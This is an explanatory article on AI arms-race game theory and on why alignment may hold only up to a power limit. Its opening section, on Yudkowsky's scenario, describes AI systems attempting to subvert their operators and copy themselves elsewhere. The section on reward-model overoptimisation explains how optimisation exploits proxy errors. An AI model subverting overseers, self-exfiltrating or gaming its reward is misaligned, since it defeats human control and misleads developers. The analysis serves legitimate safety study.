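# Arms-race dynamics in AI development when alignment holds only within power limits

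## The claim and its background

Arms-race dynamics in AI development are the pressures that push developers and governments to build and deploy powerful AI sooner and less carefully than they would without rivals. Analyses of such races usually assume that an aligned system does what its operator wants, however much computing power and freedom the operator gives it. In 2021 the writers Tony O'Connor and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a short public exchange about that assumption. Yudkowsky claimed that a realistic aligned system would stay aligned only up to some level of power, and that few facts mattered more to how a race would go.

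The claim concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as people. A single AGI could replace a company's accountants, lawyers and research chemists. An AGI is aligned if it pursues what its operators or designers intend. A misaligned AGI told to raise a firm's profits might do so by means the owners would reject, such as falsifying the accounts. Power is how much a system can bring about, which depends on its capability and on the computing, time, copies, access and autonomy that people give it. Ten thousand copies of a model running for a week with access to a company's servers have far more power than one copy answering one question. A system's power limit is the highest level of power at which its alignment still holds. If a system works as intended as a coding assistant but acts against its operators once it runs their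 whole research programme, its limit is somewhere between those two levels of power.

### The exchange of 2021

O'Connor wrote the essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict* for his website, The Metasophist. He noted that many people worried about unaligned AGI, but fewer had asked how aligned AGI would affect relations between states. He imagined two countries, each trying to develop an AGI fully under its control and each caring more about its relative power than about prosperity. He tentatively concluded that aligned AGI would not greatly raise the probability of war.

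Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists about AGI, replied in the comments under a copy of the essay. He pointed out that O'Connor was assuming that an AGI does whatever its operator wants and that everyone else believes it does. He thought the first assumption was very false and the second, unfortunately, quite realistic. The combination worried him because if every side believes its AGI will obey at any level of power, every side has reason to run it at the highest level it can, and the first to reach a lethal level kills everybody.

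He then described two ways people might get there. In the more hopeful one, the operators know that they can do limited things with the system and probably survive, but that the chance of destroying the world rises as they give it more computation. They see the system become more socially adept, learn more about the wider world, and make crude attempts to subvert them or copy itself elsewhere. Their superiors demand patches so that the work can continue, because they fear that China will otherwise get there first with a stolen copy of the code. When somebody estimates the risk, somebody else answers that it's too bad, but they need to accept another 5% risk to keep up. Yudkowsky compared them to nuclear powers that know about nuclear winter but still deploy fifty more warheads at a time, each batch adding 5% to the risk, because the other side is doing the same.

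The chance of ruin in this scenario follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off near certainty. The standard formula is

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where x would be the system's power, m the level at which disaster is as likely as not, and k the steepness. Yudkowsky gave no numbers, but the shape has a consequence that a flat "5%" hides. With k = 1, a step from five units below m to four units below raises the chance of ruin from 0.7% to 1.8%. A step of the same size that ends at m raises it from 27% to 50%. A team that judges the price of its next step by the price of its last one will be too optimistic all the way up to m. A sharp power limit is the special case in which k is very large, so that there is almost no risk just below m and near-certain ruin just above it.

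Yudkowsky called this outcome death by a poor Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no side gains by changing its own choice alone. For example, when everyone drives on the left, no driver gains by switching to the right. That equilibrium is harmless, but an equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each decide whether to take a step that adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster. The disaster would lower each developer's payoff by 100, so each step lowers both expected payoffs by 5. Pulling ahead adds 8 to a developer's payoff, and falling behind subtracts 8. If the rival holds still, stepping yields 8 − 5 = 3 and holding still yields 0. If the rival steps, stepping yields −5 − 5 = −10 and holding still yields −8 − 5 = −13. So both step, and each ends up with −10 instead of the 0 they would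 have had if both had held still, with neither ahead of the other.

But if the harm from the disaster is set at 200, holding still becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Yudkowsky's first scenario therefore requires more than rivalry. Leaders must also either see falling behind as more than a twentieth as bad as the disaster or not quite believe the estimate. Neither is hard to imagine, particularly if they expect the rival to conquer them.

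A developer that stops increasing its system's power still faces whatever hazard remains at that level for as long as it runs the system. The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, the chance of disaster within ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

In Yudkowsky's other scenario, nobody does this arithmetic. He thought this scenario was closer to the understanding that programmers and managers at the most powerful organisations were showing. The programmers see a warning sign, patch the software until the sign disappears, and conclude that they have fixed a bug, although the cause remains. They tell one another that competitors will catch up if they slow down, and that if Yudkowsky is right everyone is dead anyway, so they may as well assume he is wrong. Then they run the system on all the computing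 power they have. The leaders in the first scenario know the risk, so they could agree to stop if each trusted the other to keep the agreement. The people in this one would be harder to rescue because they think they have solved the problem and see no reason for an agreement.

O'Connor at first answered that they were discussing different things. He divided the possible futures into those with only unaligned AGI, those with only aligned AGI and those with both. Yudkowsky's scenario involved unaligned systems, which already took up most of the discussion, and O'Connor had wanted to think about aligned ones. That is a fair defence of a thought experiment. Yudkowsky replied that plausible versions of aligned AGI give a system that "remains aligned only when run within power bounds", and he considered this one of the biggest facts affecting an arms race. If he is right, O'Connor's categories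 are not stable, because an aligned system can become unaligned when its operators give it more computing power. O'Connor conceded that he had drawn too sharp a line between aligned and unaligned, and said that he would edit his text.

In the amended essay he credits Yudkowsky and allows that the distinction could be "quite fluid", but he restates the point more narrowly. On The Metasophist he now supposes that designers align an AGI by constraining its reward function (the measure of success that it learns to pursue), and that leaders in an arms race may be tempted to relax the constraints to improve performance. Yudkowsky's claim also covers cases in which the operators leave the design and its safeguards unchanged, but the system stops being aligned when they run it for longer or on more machines. Inspectors would miss these cases if they looked only for missing safeguards.

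Yudkowsky asserted the limit in these comments more than he argued for it, and the reasons for expecting one need separate treatment. A reader who doubts that the limit exists can still accept his claim that, if it does, it changes the race a great deal.

### Who is racing, and what winning would mean

A race here is a competition in which each side gains by being ahead and can speed up by taking more risk, as when two firms shorten their safety tests to launch first. O'Connor wrote about states, but another commenter objected that the natural unit was the team, meaning the people who work together and know the technical details of a system. The commenter wrote that the people at OpenAI and DeepMind were not enemies, that some were friends and most hoped for a broadly similar future, and that neither group would want to bomb the other. O'Connor replied that a team close to AGI would accumulate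 resources too noticeably for a government to leave it alone. If AGI arrived suddenly, O'Connor argued, the team would either become the government or fall under its control, and other states would treat it as a state either way.

The two of them may simply have been describing different stages. Firms compete for customers, investors and staff, and a firm that loses can usually sell something else. They also live under governments that could set one limit for all of them and punish whoever exceeded it. States compete for security, can use force, and have no authority above them, so a limit that one legislature could impose on its own firms becomes, between countries, something to negotiate and verify. The two kinds of race also feed each other. In Yudkowsky's first scenario a fear about a foreign state drives decisions inside a single project. (A stolen copy, one might add, would have much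 the same power limit as the original if the thieves ran it in the same way, and they might know less about where that limit lay.)

What the winner gets matters at least as much as who is competing. In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser. For example, a state with more missiles than its neighbour can dictate terms. Some critics of a race to AGI call it a suicide race because they expect both sides to lose massively if either one reaches AGI. In such a race, self-interest would be enough to make each side stop, provided its leaders understood the consequences.

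When alignment holds only up to a power limit, gaining power below that limit wins real contracts and military advantages, as in any arms race. Above it, everyone loses these benefits. A competitor therefore has a good reason to get close to the limit and an even better reason not to cross it. If it doesn't know where the limit lies, it can't try to get close without risking crossing it.

Some people who take the danger seriously would still race, because they fear permanent authoritarian rule more than they fear losing control of AGI. Whether this holds up depends on a conditional probability. A regime can use AGI to rule forever only if it keeps control of the AGI, so

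P(permanent tyranny) = P(control holds) × P(permanent tyranny, given that control holds)

Someone who thinks control is unlikely can agree that the last term is high and still see little reason to race, since neither side's AGI would serve its owner. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether control would hold. If alignment holds only up to some level of power, the answer depends on how powerful each side lets its system become.

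### Why the question has become practical

In 2021 the systems in this argument were hypothetical. Developers now use AI systems to help build more powerful ones, and outsiders have begun to measure the effect. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research inside the developer Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to figures in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their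 own successors). She adds that each generation that arrives sooner leaves less time to check that it is safe before it helps build the next, which matters if alignment holds only within a power limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

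None of this amounts to AGI, and the measurements disagree about how near it is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress remains exponential on some kinds of task but is weaker where the work calls for judgment; when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark charts imply. His evidence is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AGI is close, but a system could reach a power limit before it matches people at everything.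 Copies, access and autonomy also add to power, and a developer can grant those to a system whose judgment is still poor. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers.

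## How competition leads developers to accept more risk

Anyone building a dangerous technology can finish sooner by taking less care. For a developer without rivals, this is usually not worth the risk, because it could get the same prize more safely by taking a little longer. A developer with rivals may lose the prize to one of them during that extra time. Most formal models of the race to AGI are about this trade-off between care and speed, and they differ on whether the prospect of a worse disaster makes competitors more careful.

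### The leader and the runner-up

Later work usually starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

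Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. Call its lead over the runner-up Δ. If the leader chooses s, the runner-up can still win by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. So the runner-up undercuts when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, that is, when s > Δ/e

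The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e and no higher. If Δ/e is above 1, it chooses total safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. The runner-up could then win only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. It gets the same payoff by staying behind (half of 0.6), so it has no reason to try. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes no risk. The more capable team wins in all these cases, and any risk it takes is only to keep the runner-up from overtaking it.

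The formula gives the safest stable outcome, but there can be riskier ones. If enmity is 0.5 and the runner-up's safety level has dropped to 0.1, the leader can't raise its own above 0.4 without losing, and neither team gains by changing its level alone. Without an agreement, the lowest risk of disaster these two teams can expect is 40%, but they could get stuck at any level of risk up to 70%.

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged over many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 1 and enmity 1, their formula gives an average risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Halving the enmity lowers these to 42% and 67%. As μ approaches zero, so that skill hardly matters, the teams take no precautions at all. (They are safest when none of them knows how capable anyone is, themselves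 included.)

The way the prize is divided affects risk in the same way as enmity between firms. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give a fixed share of its profits to good causes. If firms pledge half and value the donations as much as a victory of their own, an enmity of 1 works like an enmity of 0.5, and the risk in the example falls from 70% to 40%. If they consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the risk falls only to 52%. Firms have most to gain from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement is the weak point, because a company that has just built the world's most powerful technology might be able to ignore the courts.

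Nobody knows what a lead of 0.3 would be in practice, or whether developers trade safety against capability one for one, so the percentages are not forecasts. The direction of the effects is more useful, and one of them is easy to miss. Because Armstrong and colleagues rescale every team's payoffs so that success is 1 and disaster is 0, enmity is really a ratio:

e = (value of winning − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of disaster)

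In this model, competitors are more careful when the disaster would be worse. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and the disaster −1, enmity is 0.5 and the leader in the example accepts a 40% risk. If the disaster is worth −9 instead, enmity is 0.1 and the leader accepts no risk.

### More firms and more money

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They found that when an industry's fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed. As a result, AGI arrives sooner, and the chance of doom once it arrives is higher.

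A textbook contest shows why rivals have this effect. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If a firm with one equal rival raises its speed by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5%. With nine equal rivals, the same step raises its chance by about 0.9%, because almost all of the gain comes at the others' expense. A firm with no rivals gains nothing, since it was already certain to win.

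Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative for a firm, yet the firms still race. This is possible because doom harms every competitor, whoever caused it. In an invented example, five equal firms compete, successful AGI is worth 10 to the winner, every firm loses 20 if doom occurs, and the chance of doom is 40%. For the winner, AGI is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a firm alone in the market would not build it. But a firm that stays in the race has a one-in-five chance of the prize and expects 0.6 × 2 − 8 = −6.8, while a firm that drops out expects −8, provided that the others carry on and the risk stays the same. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda says firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". She and her co-authors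 think this helps to explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. They needn't be hypocrites, since a rule that binds everyone could leave each of them better off.

In this model, more money for each firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. The risk can fall when there are few competitors, because a richer firm can spend more on safety as well as on speed, but it rises when there are many. A government that limits computing power in an industry of two or three firms might therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. The paper suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain.

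They also think that one firm can reduce the risk by committing itself to a slower, safer course, because its rivals should slow down too. In Armstrong's model the same commitment would backfire. If the leader in the example with enmity 0.5 commits itself to a safety level of 0.7, the runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff is then just under 0.4, compared with 0.35 if it loses. The risk of disaster rises from 40% to about 60%. The results probably differ because of how each race is decided. Armstrong's teams win for certain if they are even slightly ahead, so a small cut in safety can win the whole prize, whereas in the newer model speed only improves a firm's chances. It's not obvious that anyone knows which model is closer to the truth, though the answer matters a good deal to a company considering a voluntary pause.

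Whether more competitors mean more danger depends on the model. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analysed players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, having at least two competitors creates the danger, but each further player reduces the recklessness. All players choose the same level of activity however much they value the prize, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be stable. Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception, in which extra teams lower the risk. It arises when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, because only weak teams then cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. A merger of two laboratories might therefore reduce the danger, but a regulator would have to know more than the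 number of firms before relying on it.

A laboratory might also go too fast for reasons other than rivalry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive into three parts: the laboratory discounts the future, it bears only part of the shared hazard, and it wants to beat the others. If every AI company in the world merged, the contest would end, but the remaining company would still discount the future, and most of the people it endangered would still be outsiders.

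Competition can also lead firms to delay deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that first-mover advantages lead to premature deployment, especially when the firms' technologies are similar, but that firms may also wait in order to learn from their rivals' experiments. This gives firms a real incentive to wait when the likely failures are lawsuits and faulty products, but it does little to protect against a disaster that nobody would survive to learn from.

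### Why a larger catastrophe might not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when competitors deploy AGI. His model has two states. The one that deploys first is the leader and pays an investment I. With probability π its AGI is aligned and produces a value V, of which the other state, the follower, receives a share S. With probability 1 − π the AGI is misaligned and each state loses D. The chance of alignment grows with the time τ spent on safety research:

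π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where e is the mathematical constant and λ is how fast the research succeeds. If λ is 0.5 a year, it takes about 3.2 years to reach an 80% chance of alignment and about 6 to reach 95%. The payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers leading to following once the leader's payoff is the larger of the two. But the catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, stands in both, so it cancels. What remains is the preemption threshold, the value of AGI at which deploying first becomes better than coming second:

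V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

There is no D in it. The survival threshold, where deployment breaks even for the leader, is where the leader's payoff equals zero:

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between the two the suicide region. In this region, a state deploys AGI although it expects to lose by doing so, because it would lose even more as the follower. The region's width is V_S − V_P. (Tan's proposition reverses the subtraction, which would make the width negative.) The table gives the thresholds for an investment of 1, an 80% chance of alignment and no prize for the follower. The last column gives the value at which the two states together would break even.

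| Cost of catastrophe to each state (D) | Deployment starts (V_P) | Leader breaks even (V_S) | Width of suicide region | Both together break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 25 | 51.25 |

Suppose AGI is worth 2. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10, the leader expects a payoff of −1.4 and the follower −2. If it would mean a loss of 100, they expect −19.4 and −20. Leading is better by 0.6 in both cases, so the larger potential loss gives neither state more reason to wait.

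Tan considers two ways to close the region. One is to give the follower part of the prize, as in the pledge Bova and colleagues studied. The follower's share would have to be 40% if the catastrophe costs 10, and about 49% if it costs 100, for deployment to wait until it benefits the two states together. The other is to make the leader alone liable for an unsafe deployment. Liability works because it appears in only one of the two payoffs, so it can't cancel, but it would have to be twice the cost the catastrophe imposes on each state. Tan concedes that no company or government could put up collateral on that scale against global ruin. Smaller sums would still raise the threshold somewhat.

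The size of the catastrophe does matter in Tan's model when a state thinks itself safer than its rival, but then it speeds the race up. Leading now has an additional benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

D × (π_self − π_rival)

Suppose a state believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 70% chance. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10, the premium is 1, which offsets the whole investment, and the preemption threshold falls from 1.25 to zero. The state would then deploy an AGI of no value just to keep the rival from going first. A frightening accident could therefore accelerate the race by persuading each side that the other must not win. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, each of whom has justified his company's part in the race by saying it would be dangerous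 to leave it to others. The premium depends on what each of them believes, even though at most one can be running the safest company.

### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It examines when it would be in a state's own interest to stop developing superintelligence, defined as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it does, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing carries no risk. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W (where W is the winner's advantage), and both states lose C in a catastrophe. C therefore measures the harm from losing control relative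 to the benefit of winning.

In a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) between two equally capable states, with little uncertainty about which of two unequal states would win (σ = 0.1), a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time. The table gives the payoffs calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Both race | Pause while the rival races | Result |
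|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Preemption |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Safe Harmony |

At a cost of 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues use the name Preemption for the world in which racing is the only stable outcome. It is most common when the states are close in capability, because a little haste is then most likely to decide the winner.

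At a cost of 5, a state does best by copying its rival. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.50 and racing only 0.08. If the rival races, racing is bad but pausing is slightly worse. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, but both states prefer mutual pausing. In this world, called Trust, an agreement needs no punishment in principle, but each state has to believe that the other will keep it. At a cost of 10, in the world called Safe Harmony, a state does better by pausing even if it is sure its rival will race, so both pause. For these equally matched states, Trust begins at a cost of about 1.6 and Safe Harmony at about 8.9.

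Subversion, in which the leader pauses while the laggard cuts corners, requires one state to be clearly ahead. If a state has a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, it will pause whatever its rival does once the cost of losing control passes about 1.4, because it is likely to win anyway. The laggard sees cutting corners as its only chance, so it keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6. Subversion occurs between these two values. A large lead helped in Armstrong's model because it let the leader be careful, but here it can also leave the laggard as the one taking the risks.

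Pausing is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage. If that advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, Trust begins when the harm from a catastrophe reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. Pausing is harder when racing is less risky, so if racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, Trust would begin only when the harm reached about 2.9.

Roussel and colleagues believe the world is moving towards a stable pause because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and gathered more than 30,000 signatures, several opinion polls, the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. This is fair evidence of growing concern, but C is a ratio that also depends on how much leaders expect to gain from winning. Those expectations may have risen along with the fear, so C could have stayed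 the same or even fallen.

### Will the rival deploy anyway?

Tan and Roussel each model two self-interested states facing a catastrophe that would harm them equally. A larger catastrophe leads to a pause in one model but makes no difference in the other.

The main reason is that, in Tan's model, a state that waits still faces the catastrophe because its rival deploys instead. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default because he considers the race already under way. The model omits the outcome in which neither state deploys. If we add that outcome and give both states a payoff of 0, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium throughout the suicide region. Deployment there has negative expected value by definition, so a state that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. For example, when AGI is worth 2 and the catastrophe is a loss of 10, holding back is worth 0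 and deploying is worth −1.4.

The size of the catastrophe then matters again. The following thresholds assume that if both states rush, each is equally likely to be first, and that only the first pays for the investment, as in Tan's payoffs. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 10, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 18% likely to hold back too. If the loss is 100, the threshold falls to 1.5%.

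Tan's own paper supports this diagnosis. He contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, where the prospect of a larger catastrophe does deter a first strike because a state that waits survives. His threshold for a nuclear first strike has the same formula as the survival threshold for AGI when the follower gets no prize. He also accepts that a leader that could verify its rival was unable to deploy would again consider whether deployment was worth it at all. Tan discusses a 2025 RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the first mover's advantage. He responds that this model describes the situation before a race begins.

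This answer is not quite enough. A rival in the suicide region also expects to lose by deploying, so it too would prefer that nobody did, even in the middle of a race. It is certain to deploy only if something else is also true. It may believe that its AGI is much safer than it is, and so not think it is in the suicide region. It may value victory more, or be convinced that the other side will never stop. Such rivals are plausible, and Tan is right about a cautious state that faces one. But he has shown only that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter a state that is sure its rival will deploy.

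The cancellation also requires the chance of disaster to be the same whoever goes first. In Armstrong's model, the runner-up can win only by being less safe than the leader, so overtaking makes disaster more likely, and a larger disaster is a stronger reason not to overtake. Similarly, in Roussel's model, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18% of the time, and wins safely, which lowers the overall risk from 15% to about 12%. If C is large enough, that reduction outweighs the better odds of winning that come from racing.

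On the other hand, Roussel's mutual pause is more attractive than a real one might be. Someone still wins eventually, with perfect safety, so two equal states each have an expected payoff of 0.5. If nobody got superintelligence during a pause, both would get nothing. A state that broke such a pause and was certain to win would have a payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is how bad the catastrophe is relative to how good winning is. The pause would then be stable only if C were at least 5.7. That is well above 1.6, but it is not extreme to consider human extinction that bad.

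*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point with a model in which nothing happens if nobody builds superintelligence. Above a certain probability of doom, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma and becomes a stag hunt. In a stag hunt two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone, and each wants to hunt the stag only if the other does too. This is the structure of Roussel's Trust world. The crossover is at

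P(doom) = W / (W + D)

where W is now the benefit of winning and D is how bad doom is. If the two are equally large, the crossover is at 50%. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, it is at 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%.

The essay is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work for AGI. A state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but those who fear AGI think that building it amounts to using it. A state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thought an agreement made sense only if the probability of doom was well above 50%. He is right that retaliation is impossible, but cooperation in a stag hunt doesn't depend on it. A state keeps to the agreement because its own AGI might kill its own people.

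One commenter thought the essay might have undervalued victory. A leader might hope that superintelligence will cure ageing and save him personally from death, and for such a person winning could be nearly as good as doom is bad. This would change the ratio between the two, on which the whole result depends. How bad it is to lose doesn't affect the crossover, but it does affect how much trust the states need. Suppose the probability of doom is 15%, doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. Each state should then pause if it is more than 63% confident that the other will. If losing is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 77%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay also quotes, doubts that states could ever have such confidence, because one side could too easily break out of an agreement and gain a decisive advantage,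 a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. His objection is stronger than the commenter's, and better payoffs alone can't answer it, because the states would need some way to check on each other.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found a similar dividing line in a series of games for RAND. In his prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, cooperation would bring the most growth, but both sides sabotage each other instead. Adding new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds cumulative dangers such as misalignment. "Prisoner's dilemma" is therefore a reasonable description of the race for people who think the danger is small or falls mainly on the loser, but usually not for those who take a shared catastrophe seriously. For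 them, the practical difficulty is assuring each side that the other will cooperate.

### When the danger enters

In these models the competitors settle how dangerous AGI will be before anyone has it, or at the moment they deploy it. Armstrong's teams choose a safety level, and the winner's level fixes the risk for good. The firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide their resources between safety and speed, Tan's states accumulate years of safety research, and Roussel's choose whether to pause. Polborn's players come closest to a power limit, since disaster follows when they pass an unknown threshold, but the threshold applies to the unsafe activity by which they compete. (Fudenberg and Koh have a model in which two firms advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time.)

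None of these models lets the winner choose how much power to give the finished system. In Armstrong's model, a winner with a safety level of 0.6 faces a 40% risk of disaster whether it runs one closely watched copy or ten thousand copies with access to everything. If Yudkowsky was right about the power limit in his reply to the essay from The Metasophist, a team with a large lead could take every precaution that Armstrong's model allows, win, and still cause the disaster a year later by giving the same system more computing power. Mergers, shared prizes and slower development would have made the system safer when the team first switched it on, but they wouldn't have determined how much more power the team could safely give it.

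## Why alignment may hold only up to a limit of power

Giving a finished system more power makes it unsafe only if its alignment depends on its power. More power could weaken alignment in four main ways: the system optimises an imperfect goal harder, it gains options that nobody tested, its supervisors can no longer check its work, or it changes itself and builds successors.

### Optimising an imperfect measure

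Nobody can write down everything people want, so developers train AI systems on a substitute, usually a reward model. This second model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers, sometimes wrongly. A little optimisation mostly finds answers that score well because they are good. As the optimisation gets stronger, more of the top-scoring answers are ones the reward model has scored too highly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

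Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human judgments are expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, then optimised language models against the proxies. In one method, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The true reward followed the curve

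R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is how far the optimised model has moved from the original (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). α is how fast the true reward rises at first, and β is how fast the proxy's errors catch up. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, is back to zero when d is 5, and is negative after that. The proxy's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

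Best-of-n sampling does damage slowly. In this example, the gain peaks at about 1,400 answers and would disappear only at some 200 billion. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to score well, can lose the gain much sooner. Its curve is R(d) = d(α − β log d), which returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaks after 1,000 steps would lose the whole gain after about 2,700, if the formula holds that far.

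Gao and colleagues point out that if a proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, more optimisation would always help, though by less than the increase in the proxy score. If the noise had the same variance as the signal, half of each gain in score would be real. The decline they measured means the proxies had worse kinds of error, such as rare but very large ones.

They found no clean rule for how the peak moves with the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the developer allows a KL divergence of K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

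√min(log M, K)

The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws from a normal distribution beats the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Once K passes log M, the data can't support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which supports only twice as much optimisation and raises the best gain by about 41%. Doubling the optimisation again would take a trillion comparisons.

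In the experiments, a model with 70 billion parameters supplied the "true" preferences, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of them. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, while growth in proportion to the amount of data explained 57%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiments support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula. Nobody has yet repeated the test with human preferences.

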